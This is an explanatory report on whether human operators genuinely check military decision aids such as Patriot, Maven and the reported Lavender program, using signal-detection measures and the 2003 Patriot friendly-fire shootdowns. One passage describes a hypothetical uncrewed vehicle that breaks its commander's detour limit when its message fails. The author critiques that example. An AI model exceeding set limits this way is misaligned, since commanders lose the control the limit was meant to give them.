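# Human Judgment and AI Decision Aids Under Degraded Communications

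## What does an operator oversee, and what do jamming, delay and sensor loss take away?

A decision aid is a system that classifies, ranks or recommends and leaves the decision, at least formally, to a person. Military crews use such aids to identify what a radar has picked up, to choose a weapon and, increasingly, to find targets in drone video and satellite images. Both the aid and the person who checks its advice need data from sensors and other units. Under degraded communications, that data is lost, delayed, incomplete or false. A person can still approve a recommendation, but whether the approval is a judgment or a formality depends largely on what else that person could find out before giving it.

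Air defence automated early, so it has a long record of people supervising weapons in this way. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces the change to the 1950s. Gun crews had simply fired at whatever threatened them. With the arrival of long-range bombers and expensive missiles, commanders wanted the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each intruder, without hitting friendly fighters sent up against the same bombers. Computers took over much of the coordination. The US Army's Missile Minder system could recommend which unit should engage which threat, and Patriot, a mobile missile system fielded in 1984, moved part of that logic into the weapon itself.

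### From radar return to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station in a truck-mounted shelter and eight launchers. Suppose a friendly fighter is flying home towards the battery. When the radar detects it, the computer in the control station opens a track, a running record of the object's position, motion and assigned identity. Software then classifies the object by type, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). Deciding whose object it is, called identification, is a separate step. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an air-defence field manual, lists the possible identities as unknown, friendly and hostile.

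Once a track is labelled "hostile", the battery may engage it, so the label works as a recommendation to the crew to fire. If the engagement goes ahead, the computer sends a launch command by fibre-optic cable or radio. The radar acquires the outgoing missile, the computer steers it towards the target, and the missile's own seeker finds the target in the last part of the flight. The crew can still abort while the missile is in the air.

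*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with air-defence systems, describes what people contribute to an engagement. The radar detects and classifies objects, while humans supply outside information and context. They might know, for example, that a flight is due back at that hour, or that no neighbouring radar is tracking the supposed missile. They then judge whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement make it a valid target, and they authorise or halt the shot. After launch, they can still abort if new information arrives.

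Nearly all of this comes from outside the track. An operator can also question the track itself. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the Army has since taught trainees to query the system about its classifications. That helps if a track labeled as a ballistic missile is moving like a jet. But an operator who has only the track can test the label only against the radar data that produced it.

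### Two modes

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator approves, which puts the operator "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, which puts the operator "on the loop". The modes differ most when the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a dead screen, because the system then fires only in automatic mode.

Hawley found that the two modes differ much more in practice than they do on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. The modes roughly match neighbouring levels on that scale. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six it allows the operator a limited time to veto it. In practice, automatic mode gave crews few points at which they could influence an engagement, and Hawley describes it as mostly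 all-or-none.

Engineers adapted Patriot's control logic from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system meant for nuclear war at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the algorithms were too "brittle" for ordinary air threats, by which he means that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

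Ballistic missiles changed that. *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, a later U.S. Army manual, instructs crews to fight them in automatic mode because the operator has very little time once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. Hawley accepts this reasoning for large missile attacks, which could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot. But the reasoning depends on the classification being correct. If the software mislabels the returning fighter as a ballistic missile, the crew has only as much time to act as it would for a real one.

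Patriot also has a separate setting for identification, which another U.S. Army manual describes as either automatic or manual. With the automatic setting, a crew can be "in the loop" because it approves every shot, even though the software decides which tracks count as hostile.

### Where a second opinion comes from

An identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogator sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-46* lists the tones that one such interrogator makes. A correct coded reply produces the tone for a positive friend. If no correct reply comes, the interrogator tries again in another mode, where a reply means a possible friend. A wrong reply or no reply produces a string of short beeps, which mean "unknown". If there is no tone, the interrogator is defective or not connected to the weapon.

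A missing reply does not necessarily mean that an aircraft is hostile. Its transponder may have failed, or its crew may have set the wrong code. The difference between beeps and silence also lets the operator tell whether the aircraft did not reply or the interrogator never sent a signal.

Units share tracks and friendly positions over networks called data links. Aircraft, ships and ground forces all use Link 16, a jam-resistant data link. For the air battle, a Patriot battalion generally keeps three circuits open to its brigade, the next headquarters up: one for automatic data, one for the officers directing the battle to discuss identification, and one for their assistants to handle engagements. AM radio is a backup for the voice circuits.

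These circuits lead to people with a wider view. The battalion coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above the Army's own chain of command controls engagements. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' permission to fire on their own, even in self-defence, and Hawley reported in 2017 that it still held the authority for every shot. He also pointed out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. Dependence on headquarters has another weakness. The U.S. Army acknowledges in its guidance on defensive operations that the danger of shooting down friendly aircraft grows in such operations, especially if the enemy has hit friendly command posts.

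### Four ways to lose information

Jamming is radio interference meant to stop a receiver from picking up the signal it needs. It affects decisions mainly by removing a second source of information. If a jammer blocks the fighter's IFF reply and the battalion's data link, the crew still has a track but has no information from outside the shelter to check its label against.

A jammer carried by an aircraft can also keep a radar from measuring the aircraft's distance, though the radar can still measure its direction. To recover the distance, the Army points neighbouring batteries so that their sectors converge, and the system triangulates from their bearings. This works only while the batteries can exchange data. When a force mixes Patriot with the older Hawk missile, the Army wants at least three Patriot batteries, partly to preserve this ability.

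Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. It can be harder to notice than jamming, which usually reveals itself because messages stop, whereas a spoofed source keeps supplying data. If a false satellite-navigation signal leads the fighter to report a position ten kilometres from where it is, the data link still works, but the crew sees a friendly aircraft where there is none and an unexplained track nearby. More sources help only if somebody notices that they disagree and can work out which one is wrong.

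Latency is the delay between an event, or a message about it, and the moment the person who needs the information sees it. It leaves operators with less time to act and an outdated picture of events. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants a missile-warning tool that displays results within five seconds of data arriving, and preferably within two. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 1.25 kilometres in five seconds. The limit applies only to the software, so any earlier delay on the radio links adds to the total. Jamming can also cause latency, because a crew that falls back from a data link to voice radio has to wait while someone reads out the information the link carried automatically.

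In partial sensor loss, some of the sensors or identification sources behind the picture fail, but the picture stays on the screen. The fighter still appears as a track, perhaps with the same symbol as before, but less evidence supports it. To allow for this, the operator needs to know the system health, meaning which sensors, links and identification functions are working, and how well. Otherwise, an operator whose IFF has failed may attribute the missing reply to the aircraft rather than to the failed equipment.

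The effect also depends on which link fails. If the link between sensor and aid fails, the aid bases its recommendation on less data, and the operator may see no change at all. If the link between aid and operator fails, the recommendation doesn't reach the operator or the operator's veto doesn't reach the system. A system that needs approval then holds its fire, but one that fires unless vetoed will shoot. If the crew loses contact with its commander, everything in the shelter may work normally, but the crew can't reach the people who knew about the returning fighter.

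### AI decision aids in late 2026

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software platform for targeting and command. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains how it works. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around them. The user selects a target, and the software proposes a ranking of the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user compares these by time, distance and fuel, then orders the strike from the same screen. Language models let staff query the data in ordinary sentences and help them develop courses of action. NATO allies also use the platform.

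Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who said Maven had more than 100,000 users in September, up from about 50,000 in January. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that wider licensing took effect on 1 October. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Stanley's office runs the system, and his figures don't show how long anyone spent on a target or how many of the software's suggestions staff rejected.

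Newer tools do more of the analysis. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced in June 2026 that the department (formerly the Department of Defense) has a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. The missile-warning tool that Peck describes would issue alerts with confidence scores, for use with a person in the loop, on the loop or in automated workflows. Such scores are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ukraine's defence AI chief told Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, that the advantage will go to the system that has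 more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions".

The best-documented accidents with supervised weapons involved rule-based automation or ordinary displays. They are better evidence of how people supervise machines than of how a learned model will fail. Engineers wrote the rules in the older systems and could, in principle, trace a wrong label back to the rule that produced it. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, testified that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce substantially different outputs, and that it can be difficult to reconstruct how the more complex systems reached a recommendation (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

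In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe complications specific to agents. An agent keeps memory from one session to the next and chooses which sources to query. Each step feeds the next, so small variations build up and two runs from the same starting point can end differently. Richard, Frase and colleagues did no experiments and infer these problems mainly from the systems' design. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains the shared picture for a group of warships by querying whichever radar or sonar it rates most likely to fill a gap. The officer who comes on watch inherits that picture, including the software's earlier choices about where to look.

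## How can real oversight be told from rubber-stamping?

Oversight is substantive when the operator's checking would change the outcome in a useful share of the cases where the recommendation is wrong. An operator who would approve whether or not the recommendation was right is rubber-stamping. Suppose a Patriot crew approves an engagement and the target turns out to be an enemy missile. The log would show the same correct decision whether or not the operator had checked anything. The difference lies in what the operator would have done if the track had been a returning friendly fighter.

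Because both definitions depend on what would have happened, a single approval rarely shows whether it was real oversight or rubber-stamping. An operator's presence at the console doesn't show much either. Richard and colleagues warn against inferring oversight from it, and they left the question out of their own assessment of AI agents because answering it would require tests with human subjects.

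### Twenty seconds per target

One of the best-known allegations of rubber-stamping concerns Israel's war in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a machine-learning program, trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred and found that the program had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt the program's output without examining the raw intelligence behind it.

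An officer whom the magazine calls B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and checked only that the person was a man, which he could tell from the voice. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, since neither group has women in its military wing.

The content of this check matters more than its length. Twenty seconds is long enough to recognise a woman's voice, so the check could catch the error it was meant for, but it could not catch a wrongly marked man. The officers said the program made such errors in cases such as a Hamas member giving his phone to a son or brother, or a police officer communicating in a pattern that resembled a militant's. If the 90% figure held, about 100 of every 1,000 people marked were marked wrongly, and the check protected only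 the women among them. B. said the army lowered the score needed for a strike when it ran short of targets, so the error rate may have been higher on some days.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, which had also received the officers' accounts, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that they meet the definitions in international law.

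Outsiders can't settle the dispute. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, notes that Fortune could not verify what the unnamed officers said. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two versions at least partly consistent and says the legal and ethical question is whether anyone vets the result after the machine's first look. The IDF described its rules, while the officers described their shifts, and people under pressure can skip an examination that the rules require. It would help to know how many marked people the analysts rejected, and why, but the IDF's reply doesn't include those figures. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza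 rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which makes vetting even more important.

Some of the officers defended the practice. One said that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army accepts the program's margin of error. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. These are arguments for delegating the decision. On this account, someone made the judgment when they accepted a 10% error rate, and the individual approvals added very little to it. The account does not attribute this to jammed links or missing data, since the raw intelligence existed and the officers were not required to look at it.

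### What a person needs in order to catch an error

Air defence has had the same problem for longer, mostly with rule-based automation. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and studied five shootdowns, three of airliners and two of friendly jets hit by Patriot. They argue that successive upgrades took tasks away from operators until they did little except watch the system and step in when it failed. Stepping in at the right moment is very hard for someone who has only been watching. They add that when an engagement lasts seconds, having to approve each shot gives the operator little more than a brief chance to object. They also think militaries have come to treat this reduced role as normal without ever debating it in public.

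Bode and Watts's evidence supports part of this. They chose cases that ended in disaster, so the cases show how supervision fails but not how often, and there is no matching count of bad engagements that operators stopped. The cases also differ. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes trusted its system too little, disregarding instruments that correctly displayed an Iranian airliner's flight, and shot the airliner down.

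Bode and Watts conclude that operators have real control only if they understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and can scrutinise the system's choice, for instance by consulting other sources. They must also be able to abort. For a crew with damaged links, it helps to divide these conditions more finely into information the aid did not use, enough time, knowledge of system health, skill, authority to refuse, and a workable alternative to firing. One can test whether each is necessary by imagining the Patriot crew without it but with all the others, and asking whether they could still have saved the returning fighter.

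An operator without outside information can sometimes catch the aid's error, because a trained person may interpret the same radar data better than the software. But if the data is false or out of date, the operator and the aid will tend to make the same mistake. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, discusses the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and was probably due to outdated data in the targeting system. Anyone who checked such a target against the same outdated record would have found a match. Extra reviewers add little if they all depend on one report. Keating also recounts CNN's story that US forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because of an "entirely false" report that an analyst had produced with AI. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error.

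Some checks take much less time than others. The crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry that Bode and Watts cite. That may be enough time to ask battalion headquarters a question over a working voice circuit, but it is probably not enough to discover that the circuit has failed and find another way to ask. Commanders can save the crew some time by planning ahead, for example by keeping friendly flights out of a corridor, but this helps only in situations they foresaw.

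A crew does not need to know whether its equipment is working as long as nothing fails. Even when the IFF interrogator fails, the crew can do without that knowledge if it always treats a missing reply as meaningless. But it then gives up a useful clue whenever the interrogator is working.

Skill is harder to do without, because a spare minute or an open circuit only helps an operator who knows what to ask. Bode and Watts criticise the US Army for treating known faults in Patriot's track classification as a software problem that a technical fix would soon solve, instead of telling the crews. A crew that knew the system could mistake a friendly jet for a missile would have had a reason to use its spare minute to check for that mistake. The skill needed depends on the check, since reading a flight schedule is easier than interpreting a radar track.

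An operator who recognises the error must also be able to act on it. +972's sources said the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's markings as an order. People sometimes refuse without clear permission. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's report of an American missile launch to be false and chose not to alert his superiors. A good outcome is therefore possible without formal authority, but a procedure shouldn't depend on someone taking Petrov's risk.

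The last condition, a workable alternative, matters only when the operator is uncertain. The crew would hold its fire if it knew the track was the fighter. Usually it only suspects this, and then the decision depends on what happens if the suspicion is wrong. Let F be the harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft and W the harm from wrongly refusing to fire. Refusing is the better choice when the probability that the track is friendly exceeds W / (W + F). If the two harms are equal, the crew should refuse only when the track is more likely friendly than not. If the crew can take cover or hand the target to another battery, and this reduces W to a ninth of F, refusing is the better choice when that probability exceeds 10%. A crew with the same doubts but no alternative may be right to fire.

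### Control, judgment or command

International discussion of these questions has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, and participants disagree about what people must contribute. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it became central to United Nations talks in Geneva. Definitions vary, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws four common elements from earlier reviews: trained operators who get clear information, a way to intervene and enough time to do so, a predictable and well-tested system, and accountability throughout the system's life.

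By this standard, a crew that approves a shot without the information or time to question it has failed, even if the target was a real missile. B.'s approvals, as he described them, would also fail. Bode and Watts add that limits on where and when a weapon operates cannot make up for an operator who is unable to scrutinise its choices. Meaningful human control therefore requires nearly the same conditions as substantive oversight, but it does not specify how much information or time is enough.

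The US phrase, from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before the first track appears, for example by studying the threat, restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles for one night and accepting the remaining risk. Oversight would then fail if nobody with authority made an informed decision at any stage, or if events went beyond what the decision had covered. This standard suits weapons that are too fast for individual approval, but compliance is hard to inspect because almost any arrangement can be called appropriate. Bode and Watts describe a precedent in US law, which since 1987 has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic-missile defences use lethal fire but has never defined the term. Hawley concluded that little more than "a warm body at the system's control station"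 would satisfy the requirement.

The UN expert group has since combined the two terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues want to go further and replace control with command. They argue that close supervision slows a machine down and needs a constant link, which the enemy can jam. Under "meaningful human command", the commander states the purpose of a mission, sets limits and leaves the execution to the machine, much as Western armies already do with junior officers. Under this approach, it is a failure if the machine breaks its limits or misreads the purpose, or if the commander gives it a task for which nobody has tested it, but not if a person's approval is missing at the critical moment.

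Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour. The commander hears of it partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues consider this a success because the vehicle served the commander's purpose, although they acknowledge that it exceeded its threshold. The example is less reassuring than they suggest. If the purpose can override a limit whenever the link fails, the limit is weakest just when the commander most needs it. The approval also came after the vehicle had acted. The commander could at least have ordered the vehicle to turn round, but nobody can reverse a missile strike.

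The three standards have different implications for a crew that has lost its links. Under meaningful human control, the crew should not approve a shot that it cannot check. Under the American phrase, what is allowed depends on whether a commander had considered such a loss beforehand. Under meaningful human command, the machine could go on acting within its limits. Finding out how many wrong recommendations the crew would catch requires a measurement.

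### Counting caught errors

An operator who checks an aid has to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and psychologists have a standard way to measure how well people make such distinctions. It comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s, partly from work on radar. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. (A "hit" here is a caught error and has nothing to do with missiles.) The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right recommendations that the operator rejects. (This F is a rate, unlike the cost F above.) Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the difference between them after a conversion:

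d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(5%) is about −1.64.

In the underlying model, each recommendation leaves the operator with some amount of doubt, and the operator rejects it if the doubt passes a threshold. Doubt follows one bell curve for right recommendations and another for wrong ones. Wrong recommendations tend to cause more doubt, but the curves overlap. If both curves have the same spread, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the operator rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often, which is rubber-stamping as defined above.

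In a hypothetical example, an aid labels 1,000 tracks hostile, but 50 of them are friendly. An operator with independent data rejects the label for 80% of the friendly tracks and 5% of the hostile ones. When the links go down, the operator still rejects it for 5% of the hostile tracks but only 10% of the friendly ones. The table adds two hypothetical operators for comparison.

| Operator | Friendly tracks rejected, of 50 | Hostile tracks rejected, of 950 | Recommendations approved | d′ |
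|---|---|---|---|---|
| With independent data | 40 | 47.5 | 91% | 2.5 |
| With links down | 5 | 47.5 | 95% | 0.4 |
| Rejects 5% at random | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95% | 0 |
| Never makes a mistake | 50 | 0 | 95% | no finite value |

With independent data, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. With the links down, it is −1.28 − (−1.64), or about 0.4. When the links fail, 35 more friendly aircraft are lost, but the approval rate rises by less than four percentage points. A headquarters that monitored only approvals might conclude that the aid had improved.

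A 95% approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping. This aid is right 95% of the time, so an operator who never made a mistake would also approve 95% of its recommendations, and would approve more if the aid were better. A low approval rate doesn't prove real oversight either, since someone who rejected half the recommendations at random would look independent but have a d′ of zero. The case against the reported procedure in Gaza is that, if B.'s account is accurate, the check treated every marked man the same way, whether or not he was a militant. That case doesn't depend on how many targets the officers approved.

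Sensitivity alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't measure how readily the operator acts on doubt. If a commander punishes every wrongful refusal, the operator with independent data might become so cautious about refusing that the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.1%. With d′ still at 2.5, the hit rate would drop to about 27%, and the operator would save 14 friendly aircraft instead of 40. The operator can still distinguish friend from enemy as well as before but is less free to refuse, so anyone assessing a crew needs the hit and false-alarm rates as well as d′.

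The two rates also help in judging whether the checking is worthwhile. The operator wrongly rejects about 1.2 hostile tracks for each friendly aircraft saved with independent data, and 9.5 with the links down. Refusing anything with the links down may do more harm than good if the hostile tracks are missiles aimed at a city, but it may do little harm if they are aircraft that another battery can follow for a few more minutes.

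### Finding enough errors

Combat provides too few cases to estimate a hit rate this way. Bode and Watts count only 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and two of them were the attacks on friendly jets. It is also often unclear whether a track that the crew refused to engage was really friendly.

Trainers can supply the missing errors in exercises by labelling a few simulated friendly aircraft as hostile, mixing them with correctly labelled enemies and counting how many of the false labels the crew rejects. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. To learn how losing communications affects the crew's ability to catch errors, trainers would run comparable scenarios with the links working and with the links cut, without telling the crew about the failure.

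Measuring how reliably a crew catches planted errors takes many trials. If a crew catches 8 out of 10, its true hit rate could plausibly be between about 49% and 94% (a 95% confidence interval). If it catches 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%. The errors also have to be uncommon, because a crew that finds one in every third track will check harder than it would in war. At one planted error in 20 recommendations, 50 errors require 1,000 recommendations, so trainers would probably have to pool results from several crews. Pooled results would measure how well an army's procedure works, but they may hide a weak crew.

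Even a careful exercise can overstate or understate a crew's usual vigilance. People who expect traps are more vigilant than usual, and people who know that nobody will die may be less so. AI agents that keep memories between sessions add another problem. Richard and colleagues point out that operators can calibrate their reliance only against a defined level of performance, and that such an agent may behave differently from one week to the next without any declared update. A crew's score from the spring may then reflect how well it checked a system that has since changed, and trainers would have to repeat the exercise.

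## What went wrong when Patriot crews were cut off from the wider picture in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. Both times, Patriot's computer had labelled a track as an incoming missile. The computer followed rules written by engineers and used no machine learning.

The Army had sent Patriot to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. In 30 days of fighting, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust software designed for heavy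 missile attacks.

### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of two jets returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries.

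The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. The computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the jet met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

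A symbol on the crew's display then showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew interrogated the track by IFF and got no reply. The self-defence rules allowed the crew to fire, and it did. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the shot.

Both the Tornado and the Patriot battery had IFF problems. Ground crew had tested the jet's encrypted mode, Mode 4, before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that the jet answered any interrogation during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have shown. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the airmen could use it only if they knew theirs had failed. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode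 that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have saved the Tornado, since a power failure could have disabled both modes, but the board still concluded that their absence made the accident more likely.

The automated identification, the IFF and the human operator all failed together, but they were less independent as safeguards than Scharre describes. The missing IFF reply helped the computer reach its label, and the crew then checked the label by looking for the same reply. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the label, so the crew's check could hardly catch an error that the computer had missed.

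Checking against outside information might have worked better, but the battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery, which had voice and data links. The board suspected that poor connections had also made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes, in which case the late shipment left the crew without part of its IFF as well as a view of the surrounding airspace.

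The board thought a better understanding of the wider picture would probably have made the crew "more likely to identify ZG710 as a friendly track", even without a working IFF. The Defense Science Board's evidence suggests that this caution was justified, because the major American air-defence systems, including Patriot, AWACS radar aircraft and Aegis warships, did not reliably share tracks or match one system's tracks to another's. Even with its own equipment, the battery might have received an incomplete picture, but it could at least have asked headquarters directly whether any friendly jets were due.

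Whether the crew had time to ask is less certain. The British board put the time available at about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than 10 seconds. Neither explains how the time was measured, and the two figures may cover different parts of the sequence. The crew might have been able to make a call through the relay in a minute, but probably not in 10 seconds.

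The crew could also have checked the classification without a radio, by waiting. The board found that the system would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on the weapons Iraq had or on recognising false alarms.

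### Two official explanations

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a simpler explanation. It concluded that Patriot misidentified the Tornado because the jet's IFF had failed, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, and investigators found no negligence.

The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it counted the rules among eight contributory factors. The others were the missile criteria, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, Patriot's IFF procedures, the jet's IFF, the routing of aircraft, and the instructions to aircrew. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. The two accounts differ mainly on this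 point. If the transponder caused the accident, the remedy is a better transponder, but the British view was that a transponder failure should not have been enough to cause two deaths.

The British explanation is more convincing because IFF failures were foreseeable. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, queries from too many interrogators had overloaded aircraft transponders in earlier tests. Crews should therefore have expected some friendly aircraft not to answer when the sky was busy.

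Early news coverage suggested the airmen were at fault. Government Executive relayed a report that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft, and other stories said its crew had left the IFF off. The board found that the navigator had not switched it off and that the jet had followed the published speeds and heights for its return. However, those procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

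### The F/A-18 and the "second look"

After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, batteries therefore put their launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode. The computer went on classifying tracks and selecting targets, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading towards it and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile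 was real.

The reports probably deserved much less confidence. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles. In that case the batteries' reports were not independent, because the interference that caused a false track at one battery could also cause false tracks at the others.

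The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from the command centre, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode and the computer had already classified a track as a valid target, so a launcher could fire without further action once it was ready. The battery near the front launched two interceptors, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying one of the F/A-18s.

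Accounts of the order differ. The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command as saying that the battery was ordered "to launch status" and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This better fits Hawley's version, in which nobody knowingly approved a shot. By contrast, Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation, according to which an operator approved Patriot's recommendation to fire without independently examining the information.

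It is also uncertain what the computer was tracking. Central Command concluded that the batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley believes that they fired at a track that matched no real object. The interceptor turned on its seeker near the predicted meeting point, searched for a ballistic missile, and found the F/A-18 instead. Investigators had little data to settle the question. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for the Texas television station CBS 11, reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

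On Hawley's account, the second look failed because the director could control only whether a launcher was ready. A launcher on standby could not fire, but a ready launcher fired automatically at any track the computer judged to be a threat, so the director could not keep one ready while somebody examined the track. If the missile had been real, people could have died because the launchers were on standby, so the director had good reason to ready them before the examination was finished. Patriot later gained a feature called Weapon Safe, which prevents automatic firing until an operator explicitly consents to the engagement, as Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

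### What the crews could have known

The battalion had more reason for doubt than the reports that night suggested. Riggs was embedded with it before the attack and saw false missile tracks appear on its screens in Kuwait. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, once burst into the operations centre shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down an F/A-18. An Army document that the think tank GlobalSecurity.org found on a military website shows a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion. The Army had not passed this on to Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

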